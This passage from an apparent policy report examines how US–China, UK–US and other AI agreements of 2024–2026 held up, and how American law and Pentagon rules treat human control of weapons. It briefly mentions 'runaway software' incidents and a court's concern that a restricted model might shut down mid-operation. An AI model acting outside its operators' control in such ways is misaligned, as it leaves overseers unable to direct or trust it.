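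The arrangement has a practical advantage because trade officials have money at stake and so keep meeting. The Board of Trade held its first session by video on 13 November, as part of a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its agriculture group met ten days later. The meeting produced no announced agreement and no date for the next one. An AI dialogue scheduled alongside these meetings can use the same officials, rooms and travel dates.

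When AI talks are tied to trade consultations, a dispute that has nothing to do with AI can stop them. If the United States raised tariffs on Chinese steel and China cancelled the trade consultations in protest, an AI round scheduled for the same week would probably be cancelled too, even if both governments had wanted it. A separate AI dialogue run by diplomats might survive the steel dispute, although a government looking for an easy way to show anger could cancel that as well.

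Bessent is also an unusual person to lead cooperation with China. KJZZ describes him as the more hawkish voice in a cabinet divided over chips, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling them to China. Bessent's hawkishness could help the dialogue at home, because opponents would find it harder to accuse him of being soft on China. But his Chinese counterparts know that he is trying to limit their computing power while asking them to report their AI accidents.

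In September, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work is separate from Bessent's dialogue, and nothing published so far connects it to his account of human involvement.

### Why the talks stopped

The simplest explanation for the gap in 2025 is the change of president. Trump's officials had no political reason to continue a dialogue that Biden had started, and the Lima readout had not assigned anyone to follow it up. Later evidence fits this explanation, since Bessent called his dialogue new, a different department ran it, and no known administration statement cites the Lima sentence. But there is also no known meeting in the eight months between Geneva and the end of Biden's term, so the talks may have stalled before Trump took office, in which case he only failed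 to revive them.

Worsening relations could also have caused the gap. The United States and China fought a tariff war in 2025 before agreeing a truce, and officials who are raising tariffs have little time or goodwill for talks about AI. The truce would explain why the talks resumed under the same president who had let them lapse, which the change of president cannot. The talks also resumed within the trade consultations, as one would expect if calmer trade relations had made them possible.

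These explanations are hard to separate because the new president also brought the new tariffs. Telling them apart would require a period in which the presidency changed but relations stayed calm, or one in which relations collapsed under a president who had already started a dialogue. Neither happened from 2023 to 2026, when the American presidency changed once and Xi remained in power.

A third influence was the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* noted that prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter rules for weeks before the September summit. The Hugging Face break-in had also given the two governments a specific incident to worry about. They might have started talking in 2026 under any president, and even with somewhat worse relations, because runaway software had become a real problem. This would also explain why the new agenda is about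 incidents, whereas the Lima promise was about nuclear weapons.

The change of president probably explains the new format and vocabulary better than it explains the gap in talks. Trade relations and the incidents of 2026 are more plausible reasons why the talks resumed. These explanations are tentative because only two meetings are known.

The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, which may soon provide a better test. If it expires and the AI talks stop while Trump and Xi are both still in office, relations between the countries will look like a stronger influence than who leads them. If officials keep meeting about AI after the truce lapses, the dialogue depends less on the trade talks than its place in them suggests. Testing the effect of a change of leader will take longer. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "As long as you and I are in charge",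 a clear example of Vattel's "personal" promise.

### The four tests applied

The table applies the four tests of durability to each announcement as of 4 December 2026. "None known" means no public evidence has turned up.

| Announcement | Words repeated | Meetings held | National rules changed | Compliance observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: talks on AI | In part, when the leaders discussed AI risks at Lima | One, in Geneva in May 2024 | None known | Yes, for the one meeting |
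| Lima, November 2024: human control over nuclear use | None known by the Trump administration; Xi has used a broader formula | None known until September 2026 | None known | No |
| Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, by both governments within weeks | One just before the summit; none known since | None known | Not yet: no known November round or working channel |
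| Shenzhen, November 2026: human involvement, as Bessent described it | No written text to repeat; Xi called for human control in general | None known | None known | No |

One conversation was enough to fulfil the Woodside promise, so it scores well on meetings. The Lima promise scores badly on that measure, but the measure doesn't show how either country controls its nuclear weapons.

The two newest promises deserve some patience. Bessent described the Shenzhen promise only two weeks before 4 December, which is too little time for any army to rewrite its manuals. The Washington promise is ten weeks old and more open to criticism, because the governments set themselves a deadline. It also seems to require new rules at home, since a government cannot warn a rival about an accident that a company has not reported. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge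 Group, told VOA that each government would first need a system that requires its large AI companies to report serious incidents.

### How much more the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most that relations allow. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in China's position has little interest in limits that would preserve the gap, and the leader fears that any limit would help its rival close it. McGuire still sees some use in dialogue as a confidence-building measure, a step that doesn't limit weapons but makes each side less likely to misread the other.

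Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. This is compatible with McGuire's explanation of why the talks may achieve little. Chan himself thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Other specialists set a lower standard for success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. If they are right, even a short meeting with no announcement would be worth having.

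The events of November mostly support McGuire. The leaders met, Trump announced guardrails and Bessent reported a rule about human involvement, but neither government is known to have published a new AI commitment that both had accepted. The evidence against him is that Trump and Xi apparently became willing to discuss military AI, when in September they had agreed only to exchange views and set up a channel. Whether this amounts to more than talk depends on what the two governments will put in writing. They have an early chance to do so at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

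## AI agreements between allies and other pairs of governments

The effect of a new president cannot be separated from that of worsening relations in the US–China record. Britain and the United States trust each other far more. Since they first agreed to test AI together, Britain has gone from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, and the United States from Biden to Trump. Their testing institutes carried on through these changes. But in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from the British institute, which regained access only after British ministers lobbied for it.

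### The 2024 memorandum

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking. Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2024 linking the two institutes, according to a UK government press release (2024).

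The official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), is worded throughout in terms of intentions. The institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, do research together, share information and explore staff exchanges. Their most specific aim was to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. An outsider could check whether they did so, but the test required little of either side, since anybody can use a public model.

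The summary contains no promise of access to models before their release, an omission that became important later. Companies own the models and decide who sees them early. The institutes also planned to share information only as far as national laws and contracts allowed. For example, if an American company gave the British institute access to a model under a confidentiality agreement, the British testers might be unable to show the Americans their results.

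### New names for the institutes

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. The remit moved towards national security. A letter from Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT's *Letter AI Security Institute*), lists the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners. In a statement to Parliament that month, reprinted by the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the government still said that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

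By September 2025 the American institute had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these built on earlier partnerships, which officials had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI plan. The work itself seems to have changed less. CAISI's evaluators examine models before release, often with some safeguards removed, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A minister told Parliament that the British institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

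These totals show that each institute kept testing, but they are poor evidence that the two tested together. Better evidence comes from October 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic, another American laboratory, both reported that they had worked with the two institutes to evaluate and strengthen the safeguards on their models. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the British institute had highlighted its partnership with the Americans on model security a few weeks earlier. So cooperation continued after the change of president and both name changes. It is harder to say how closely the institutes worked together, because a company can invite both to test the same model without either learning the other's methods.

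The British institute did much of its best-known work on its own. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. It relied on its own voluntary agreements with the companies for both tests. Outsiders cannot count all the joint or separate tests, because the government declined in January 2026 to give "a running commentary" on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

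### The Technology Prosperity Deal

During Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House said in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership.

The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, shows the new focus. It gives the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work on measurement and standards for AI models, study what the most advanced models can do and exchange staff. The memorandum drops the earlier aim of at least one joint test, and it lists the institutes' work alongside the promotion of American and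 British exports of chips, data centres and models. Even so, an engineer on loan from one institute to the other could probably have done the same job under either memorandum.

The deal "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two governments had reached that May. The newer deal commits no money, and either government can leave it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date.

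The United States suspended the deal in December, less than three months after signing it. British officials confirmed this to the Financial Times and said the Americans wanted concessions in areas of trade outside technology, according to Business Recorder's *US suspends technology deal with Britain, FT reports* (2025). American complaints included British rules on food and industrial goods. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. His phrase is very close to the condition in the deal's text, and that condition apparently let the United States stop work without using the notice clause.

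Work on the UK-US tech deal restarted tentatively in February 2026, on civil nuclear energy and a fusion summit, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were making no progress, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which summarised the same Financial Times article. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a revival that was still only partial by late October. The two governments had not settled their disputes over British online safety rules and Britain's 2 per cent tax on large digital companies' revenue from British users. Companies had also abandoned some of the investments they had announced alongside the deal.

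The suspension did not formally change the 2024 memorandum, because the two governments had written that the deal was not meant to alter their existing agreements. The British institute also continued to receive American models. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had received Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

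### How Britain lost and regained early access

The rules in Washington were already changing by then. An executive order that June set up a voluntary arrangement for the US government to see the most capable models before any "trusted partner" did, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a British defence research institute. The Commerce Department also required Anthropic to get licences before releasing its two most advanced models to foreigners.

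On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to the British institute. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In explanation, a senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

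The request officially concerned only who tested first, but the order matters when time is short. Suppose a company finishes a model four weeks before release and the British institute needs two weeks to test it. If American officials take the first three weeks, the British testers have one week left and must either drop half their tests or finish after the model is released.

The report appeared in the same week that Burnham met Trump in New York and the British government announced a new defence partnership with the United States on AI and autonomous systems. The two governments were announcing closer cooperation on military AI while one of them was restricting what the other could see of civilian models. The partnership links a British defence taskforce to the Pentagon's AI office, and Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that the British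 government had published no detailed timetable, budget or list of projects.

The Trump administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he credited weeks of talks with the US government and the laboratories, some of them at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland. Ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so the size of the breach is uncertain.

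When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was probably right to be cautious, because the arrangement he described came out of conversations, and the White House did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

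### Britain's agreements with other countries

Britain's partnership with Canada has gone more smoothly. The two governments announced it in May 2024 and renewed it in October 2026, after both countries had changed prime ministers. The renewal, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, adds common security standards and the use of intelligence channels for sensitive reports. It also provides for "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". That is a modest commitment two and a half years after the first announcement, but the agreement has lasted and become more detailed.

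A memorandum of May 2026 between the British and Australian institutes covers much the same subjects. According to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, it provides for sharing information, research findings and testing practice. DSIT ceased to exist within about two months, and Computer Weekly calls it "now-defunct" in an article on the change of government that July. The British institute continued to operate, and Narayan, who had signed the memorandum under Starmer, kept the AI brief under Burnham.

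Starmer and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, declared a strategic partnership between Britain and Norway in December 2024. In November 2026, after Starmer had left office, ministers from both countries cited that declaration as the basis for new work on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* commits the two governments to "explore" cooperation between their testing bodies and between their military AI units.

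These texts are mostly about testing and contain little on human control. But in an interview on 3 December 2026, during a visit to India, Narayan said that Britain and India shared an understanding that AI must remain under human control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. Like Bessent's account of Shenzhen, this is one minister's description of what another government thinks. Narayan claimed less than Bessent, since he called Burnham's position "very consistent" with India's focus but did not report a rule that the two countries had agreed.

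| Understanding | Promise | Who carries it out | Known result | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, April 2024 | Common testing methods and at least one joint test | The two AI institutes | Both worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards in 2025 | No known withdrawal |
| UK–US technology deal, September 2025 | Work on standards, model capabilities and staff exchange, among much else | The institutes, science agencies and a planned ministerial group | Talks on nuclear energy | Partly revived at last report; AI part stalled in February |
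| UK–US defence partnership, September 2026 | AI and autonomous systems that work together | A British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office | Too early to judge | Announced without a detailed timetable or budget |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Cooperation on the science of AI safety | The two governments | A second, more detailed agreement | Renewed in October 2026 |
| UK–Australia, May 2026 | Shared information and research | The two AI institutes | Too early to judge | No known withdrawal |
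| UK–Norway, November 2026 | To explore cooperation on testing, defence and computing | Ministries, testing bodies and military AI units | Too early to judge | Three weeks old |

### Agencies and leaders

Many officials would expect an agreement between agencies to outlast one between leaders, and parts of this record support that view. The British and American institutes were still partners after both had changed their names and both countries had changed leaders. The technology deal, which Trump had called historic, stopped within three months because of an argument about food and industrial rules. People who test software had no reason to stop talking to each other over that argument. Agency work also costs little and attracts little attention, so a new leader gains almost nothing by cancelling it.

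The comparison is imperfect, though, because two cabinet ministers signed the 2024 memorandum and agencies only carried it out. The technology deal also gave work to agencies, including the same two institutes. The main difference between the texts was that the technology deal made cooperation depend on trade. Agencies also tend to agree on dull technical questions, while leaders take on disputes about tariffs and weapons, and an agreement on a dull question would probably last longer whoever signed it. A leader's agreement can also outlast the leader, as Starmer's declaration with Norway was still useful to his successor's ministers.

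The events of September 2026 are the most serious evidence against relying on agencies. The institutes' cooperation had survived for more than two years partly because nobody in the White House had much reason to interfere. Once officials there saw new models as a matter of national security, a request to two companies was enough to threaten the British institute's most valuable work, and politicians had to repair the damage. An agency can keep a promise through a change of leader if the new leader does not object, but it has no power to hold a leader who objects to that promise.

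Whether an agreement is tied to other disputes is therefore a better guide to how long it will last than the rank of the people who sign it. The American AI dialogue with China is part of trade consultations, so it has the same weakness as the technology deal.

### Whether allies need a written agreement

There is some evidence that the written agreements made no difference in any of these cases. Britain and the United States have shared secrets for generations, so their AI testers might have worked together without a memorandum. American companies let the British institute test their models under separate voluntary agreements, and continued to do so for months after the technology deal stopped. The 2024 memorandum did not prevent a loss of access, and Narayan credited conversations with restoring it.

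A memorandum can help allies in smaller, more practical ways. A new official can learn from it which foreign office to call, and a manager can use it to justify lending an engineer for six months. The next government can also renew it, as Britain and Canada did. These effects are hard to prove, because nobody can observe how the same two allies would have acted without the memorandum. Friendly governments also sign memorandums when they already mean to cooperate, so later cooperation is weak evidence that the memorandum caused it.

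The allies' papers were also vague about access to AI models, the one point that turned out to matter. Researchers at the University of Surrey, responding to the American licence rule of June 2026, recommended that countries negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of depending on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee might say that the United States will finish its own review at least two weeks before a model's release and then let the British institute begin. A president could still break the guarantee, but British officials would know once the deadline passed, and they could object by citing the text his government had signed.

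## Whether national law and military rules carry the promise

Neither the United States nor China is known to have changed a military rule because of what the leaders promised in Lima or Shenzhen. The Pentagon already had a directive on autonomous weapons, and Trump ordered it to revise that directive in June 2026. Congress added a short passage on nuclear decisions to a defence law in December 2024. China has published principles on military AI but is not known to have published any rule on how its armed forces apply them.

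### How hard each kind of rule is to change

A promise in a readout, such as the Lima sentence, can lapse without being rescinded, but a rule stays in force until someone with the authority changes it. In October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which set out how agencies should use AI while protecting privacy and human rights. It remained in force for the first sixteen months of Trump's term. Trump then rescinded it through his own memorandum, NSPM-11, according to the law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

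One signature was enough to end Biden's memorandum. The Pentagon can rewrite its directives without a vote in Congress, and a president can order it to. A statute is much harder to change, because both houses must pass a new law and the president must sign it, or two thirds of each house must override a veto.

Statutes also differ in how long they last. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a ban on deploying fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, which Congress had repeated in every annual defence act since fiscal year 2017. Congress put the ban into Title 10, the permanent code for the armed forces, in the act for 2026. Opponents could previously end the ban by keeping it out of the next year's bill, but now they would need to pass a repeal.

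### The American law on nuclear decisions

As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These safeguards include the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

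This principle concerns what happens after the president has decided to use nuclear weapons, whereas the Lima sentence concerned the decision itself. A missile crew must do something, such as turn a key, before the weapon launches. The section also covers the messages a crew uses to confirm that an order is genuine, so it covers more of nuclear command and control than the Lima sentence did.

The section has little legal force. Its title begins "Sense of Congress", according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. A sense of Congress is a formal statement of opinion that imposes no duties or penalties, and the passage's use of "should" is consistent with this. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described Congress as directing that nuclear weapons remain under meaningful human control, which is stronger than the text.

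The final FY2025 defence bill appeared a few weeks after the Lima meeting. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) linked the bill's nuclear passage to the position Biden and Xi shared. The meeting probably did not cause the passage, since Congress spends most of a year on a defence bill. The passage changed no known procedure, but it is still law under a president who has not repeated the Lima statement.

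Senators have proposed firmer rules. One bill would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI to carry out the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Congress had not settled the final text of the act as of October 2026. Like the Lima sentence, these bans would still allow a program to recommend a launch.

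### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on conventional weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy defence secretary. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

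The directive has a long glossary, but "appropriate levels" is not in it. The phrase leaves room for very different arrangements. A pilot may choose each target herself, or a commander may choose an area and a time and let the weapon find targets there. The rule sorts weapons by what they do once someone has switched them on:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.
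- An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

Engineers often say that a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop" and a supervised one has a human "on the loop." Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains this rough match. American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that the original directive neither required one nor banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 text did not add either rule.

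US Defense Department policy requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop or get input from an operator. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research.

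Many defensive systems need no such review. The automatic missile battery that shot down a patrol aircraft in the earlier example would probably be exempt, because it guarded a staffed base against a fast attack and its crew could switch it off. Under the directive, the loss of the aircraft would count as an "unintended engagement". Designers must make such engagements less likely, but the directive would not require an officer to approve each shot.

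The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole and cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. Congress has since passed legislation on notice of waivers, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. Notice lets members object but does not by itself stop a waiver.

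The directive does not cover cyber operations or systems that are not weapons. A program that only recommends targets might therefore not be covered, even though an officer with twenty seconds to approve each recommendation may have very little control over the result.

Only the weakest of Bessent's three wordings, that a human must be involved in launching a major operation, would clearly require no change to the directive. If AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", the Pentagon would have to bar some weapons that the directive lets senior officials approve. If humans must take part in "any military decisions", the directive would also have to cover supply software and target lists. The directive is older than any of these promises, so it shows what the Pentagon was already willing to accept.

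### The rewrite and the new command

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. As of 2 December, there was no known report that he had done so. The 2023 text therefore still seems to be in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without saying so.

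The paragraph ordering the update does not specify whether "appropriate levels of human judgment" must stay. It calls for a yearly review and for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", in the White House text's fuller wording. The 2012 directive had a ten-year term, which Lawfare gives as one reason for the 2023 revision. Lawfare also reports that some leaders had treated the unclear old rule as a barrier to building any autonomous systems. A yearly review could clear up such confusion sooner, but it also gives officials a regular opportunity to loosen the rule.

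A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a hurried rewrite could weaken testing and lead to accidental attacks on American troops or on civilians in countries that host them (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident. On his argument, careful human control protects American power as well as civilians, so the United States would have reason to keep it even if China did not.

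American military doctrine was already moving towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance without announcing the change. The new guidance predicts a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. These are predictions, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A person monitoring a system with the power to stop it might count as "involved", but would hardly be "firmly in command", the standard Bessent set in his speech of 10 November.

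Hegseth also wants a single military command for drones and other autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November, ten days after Bessent's interview, set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The mission statement that Vincent quotes is about speed, scale and cost, and does not mention human judgment. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the planned commander would need Senate confirmation. Senators could then publicly ask whether the nominee had received any instruction based on Shenzhen.

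Written rules also depend on the people who apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects had just begun. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which is weaker than a directive. But the office that teaches them had filled only three of its ten posts, and that shortage would weaken a directive too.

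### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Talks failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a security risk to military supply chains.

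Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" was consistent with its own directive, which allows such weapons after review. Anthropic was in effect asking for a contractual ban that American policy does not contain. The phrase "all lawful purposes" also has no fixed meaning, so if the Pentagon loosened the directive, a contract containing it would permit the new uses without any change to its text.

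In September an appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one, accepting that a restricted model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel label, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on safety. Neither ruling is reported to have settled how much human judgment is "appropriate". The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier set a stricter limit than its own, but it does not show that the Pentagon had built or ordered an autonomous weapon that used Claude.

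### What China has published

China's oldest relevant promise, made at its first nuclear test in 1964, is never to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge limits when China may use them but does not cover who or what makes the decision. It could still make human control easier to keep, because a state that intends only to retaliate can wait until it knows an attack has happened, as long as enough of its weapons and communications survive. A state that plans to launch before the enemy's missiles land has only minutes to decide, which gives it more reason to rely on software.

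In 2021, China issued a position paper on military AI that called for weapons to stay under human control and urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it distinguished acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control for its whole task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways people do not expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch is acceptable. The American directive leads to a similar result through its review process.

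Kitsch Liao, the Atlantic Council specialist, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. If so, its planners have a reason to shorten human review, whatever the diplomats write. In its position papers, China warns all countries against a race for advantage. This is the closest it comes to answering the concern, but the warning does not show how its own military trains officers. In its new targeting doctrine, the American military also expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", so the motive is not only Chinese.

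Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces, so he could require human control, or end that requirement, without a public vote. China may already have a strict internal rule, but foreign governments would have trouble learning that it exists or that a later leader had repealed it.

| Rule or statement | What it asks of people | Who can change it | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
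| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | To act before a presidential nuclear order takes effect | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | In force as a statement of opinion |
| Directive 3000.09 | To exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment | The Pentagon, or the president by order | Update due in September, none known |
| US targeting doctrine | To start actions now, perhaps only to monitor them later | The Pentagon | Revised in April 2026 |
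| Chinese position papers on military AI | To keep weapons under human control | The Chinese government | No known published military rule |

### Whether Congress must hear of the promise

American law lets Congress learn of some promises that never become rules. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to send Congress the binding agreements it makes without a Senate vote. A 2022 amendment extended this duty to non-binding agreements that could reasonably be expected to affect foreign policy significantly, or that the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. The amendment exempts non-binding agreements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

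A shared limit on military AI between the United States and China would almost certainly be significant enough for the law to cover, but the law requires a text. In the 1970s Congress required officials to write down binding oral agreements, but it is doubtful that this duty covers a non-binding conversation. The State Department could argue that the presidents had only exchanged views, and Bessent's three wordings would support that argument. A committee chair could at least send a written question pressing the department to produce a text or say that there was none.

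Treasury officials lead the AI dialogue and could not easily claim the exemption. The Pentagon is best placed to turn the promise into a usable rule, and it could probably keep the text out of the reports to Congress if the two armed forces put the promise into their planned memorandum on crisis communication.

### A law that binds only one side

A statute would avoid the weaknesses of the other forms because a new president could not end it alone, China could read it, and members of Congress could question officials about it each year. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would require personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This would keep the directive's phrase in law even if the directive were rewritten. But NOTUS notes that the draft does not describe what that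 judgment would look like, so the Pentagon would still largely decide what the phrase meant. The draft's requirement to report incidents with autonomous weapons may do more, because Congress could compare what happened with what the law requires.

The main objection is that an American law cannot bind China. Suppose forty drones will reach a ship within two minutes, and the law requires an officer to approve each shot. If each approval takes six seconds, he can approve only twenty shots in that time. A rival ship with automatic defences could fire at all forty drones. The Congressional Research Service reports a related worry among American defence leaders, who say competitors' choices may force the United States to develop lethal autonomous weapons.

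This is a good argument against requiring approval for every defensive shot, which the directive already avoids. It is much weaker for nuclear weapons, because a country whose submarines can survive an attack gains little from letting software order a strike and risks catastrophe if the software is wrong. The United States would therefore give up almost nothing by banning AI from that decision in law, even if China never passed a matching ban. For other attacks, the disadvantage of acting alone is greater, and a law might need to let the president suspend the limit if China abandoned it. The president would then need a way to know that China had done so.

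## How earlier security understandings between rivals fared

Long before leaders discussed AI at summits, the United States made security arrangements with Moscow and Beijing, although neither side could simply trust the other to comply. Of the five arrangements below, two cover encounters between ships and aircraft at sea, and the others cover the aiming of nuclear missiles, the hacking of companies and emergency contact between generals. The 1972 naval agreement with the Soviet Union has the best record, and its breaches were also the easiest to see. Outsiders cannot tell how long the United States or Russia kept its 1994 promise not to aim nuclear missiles at the other.

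### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

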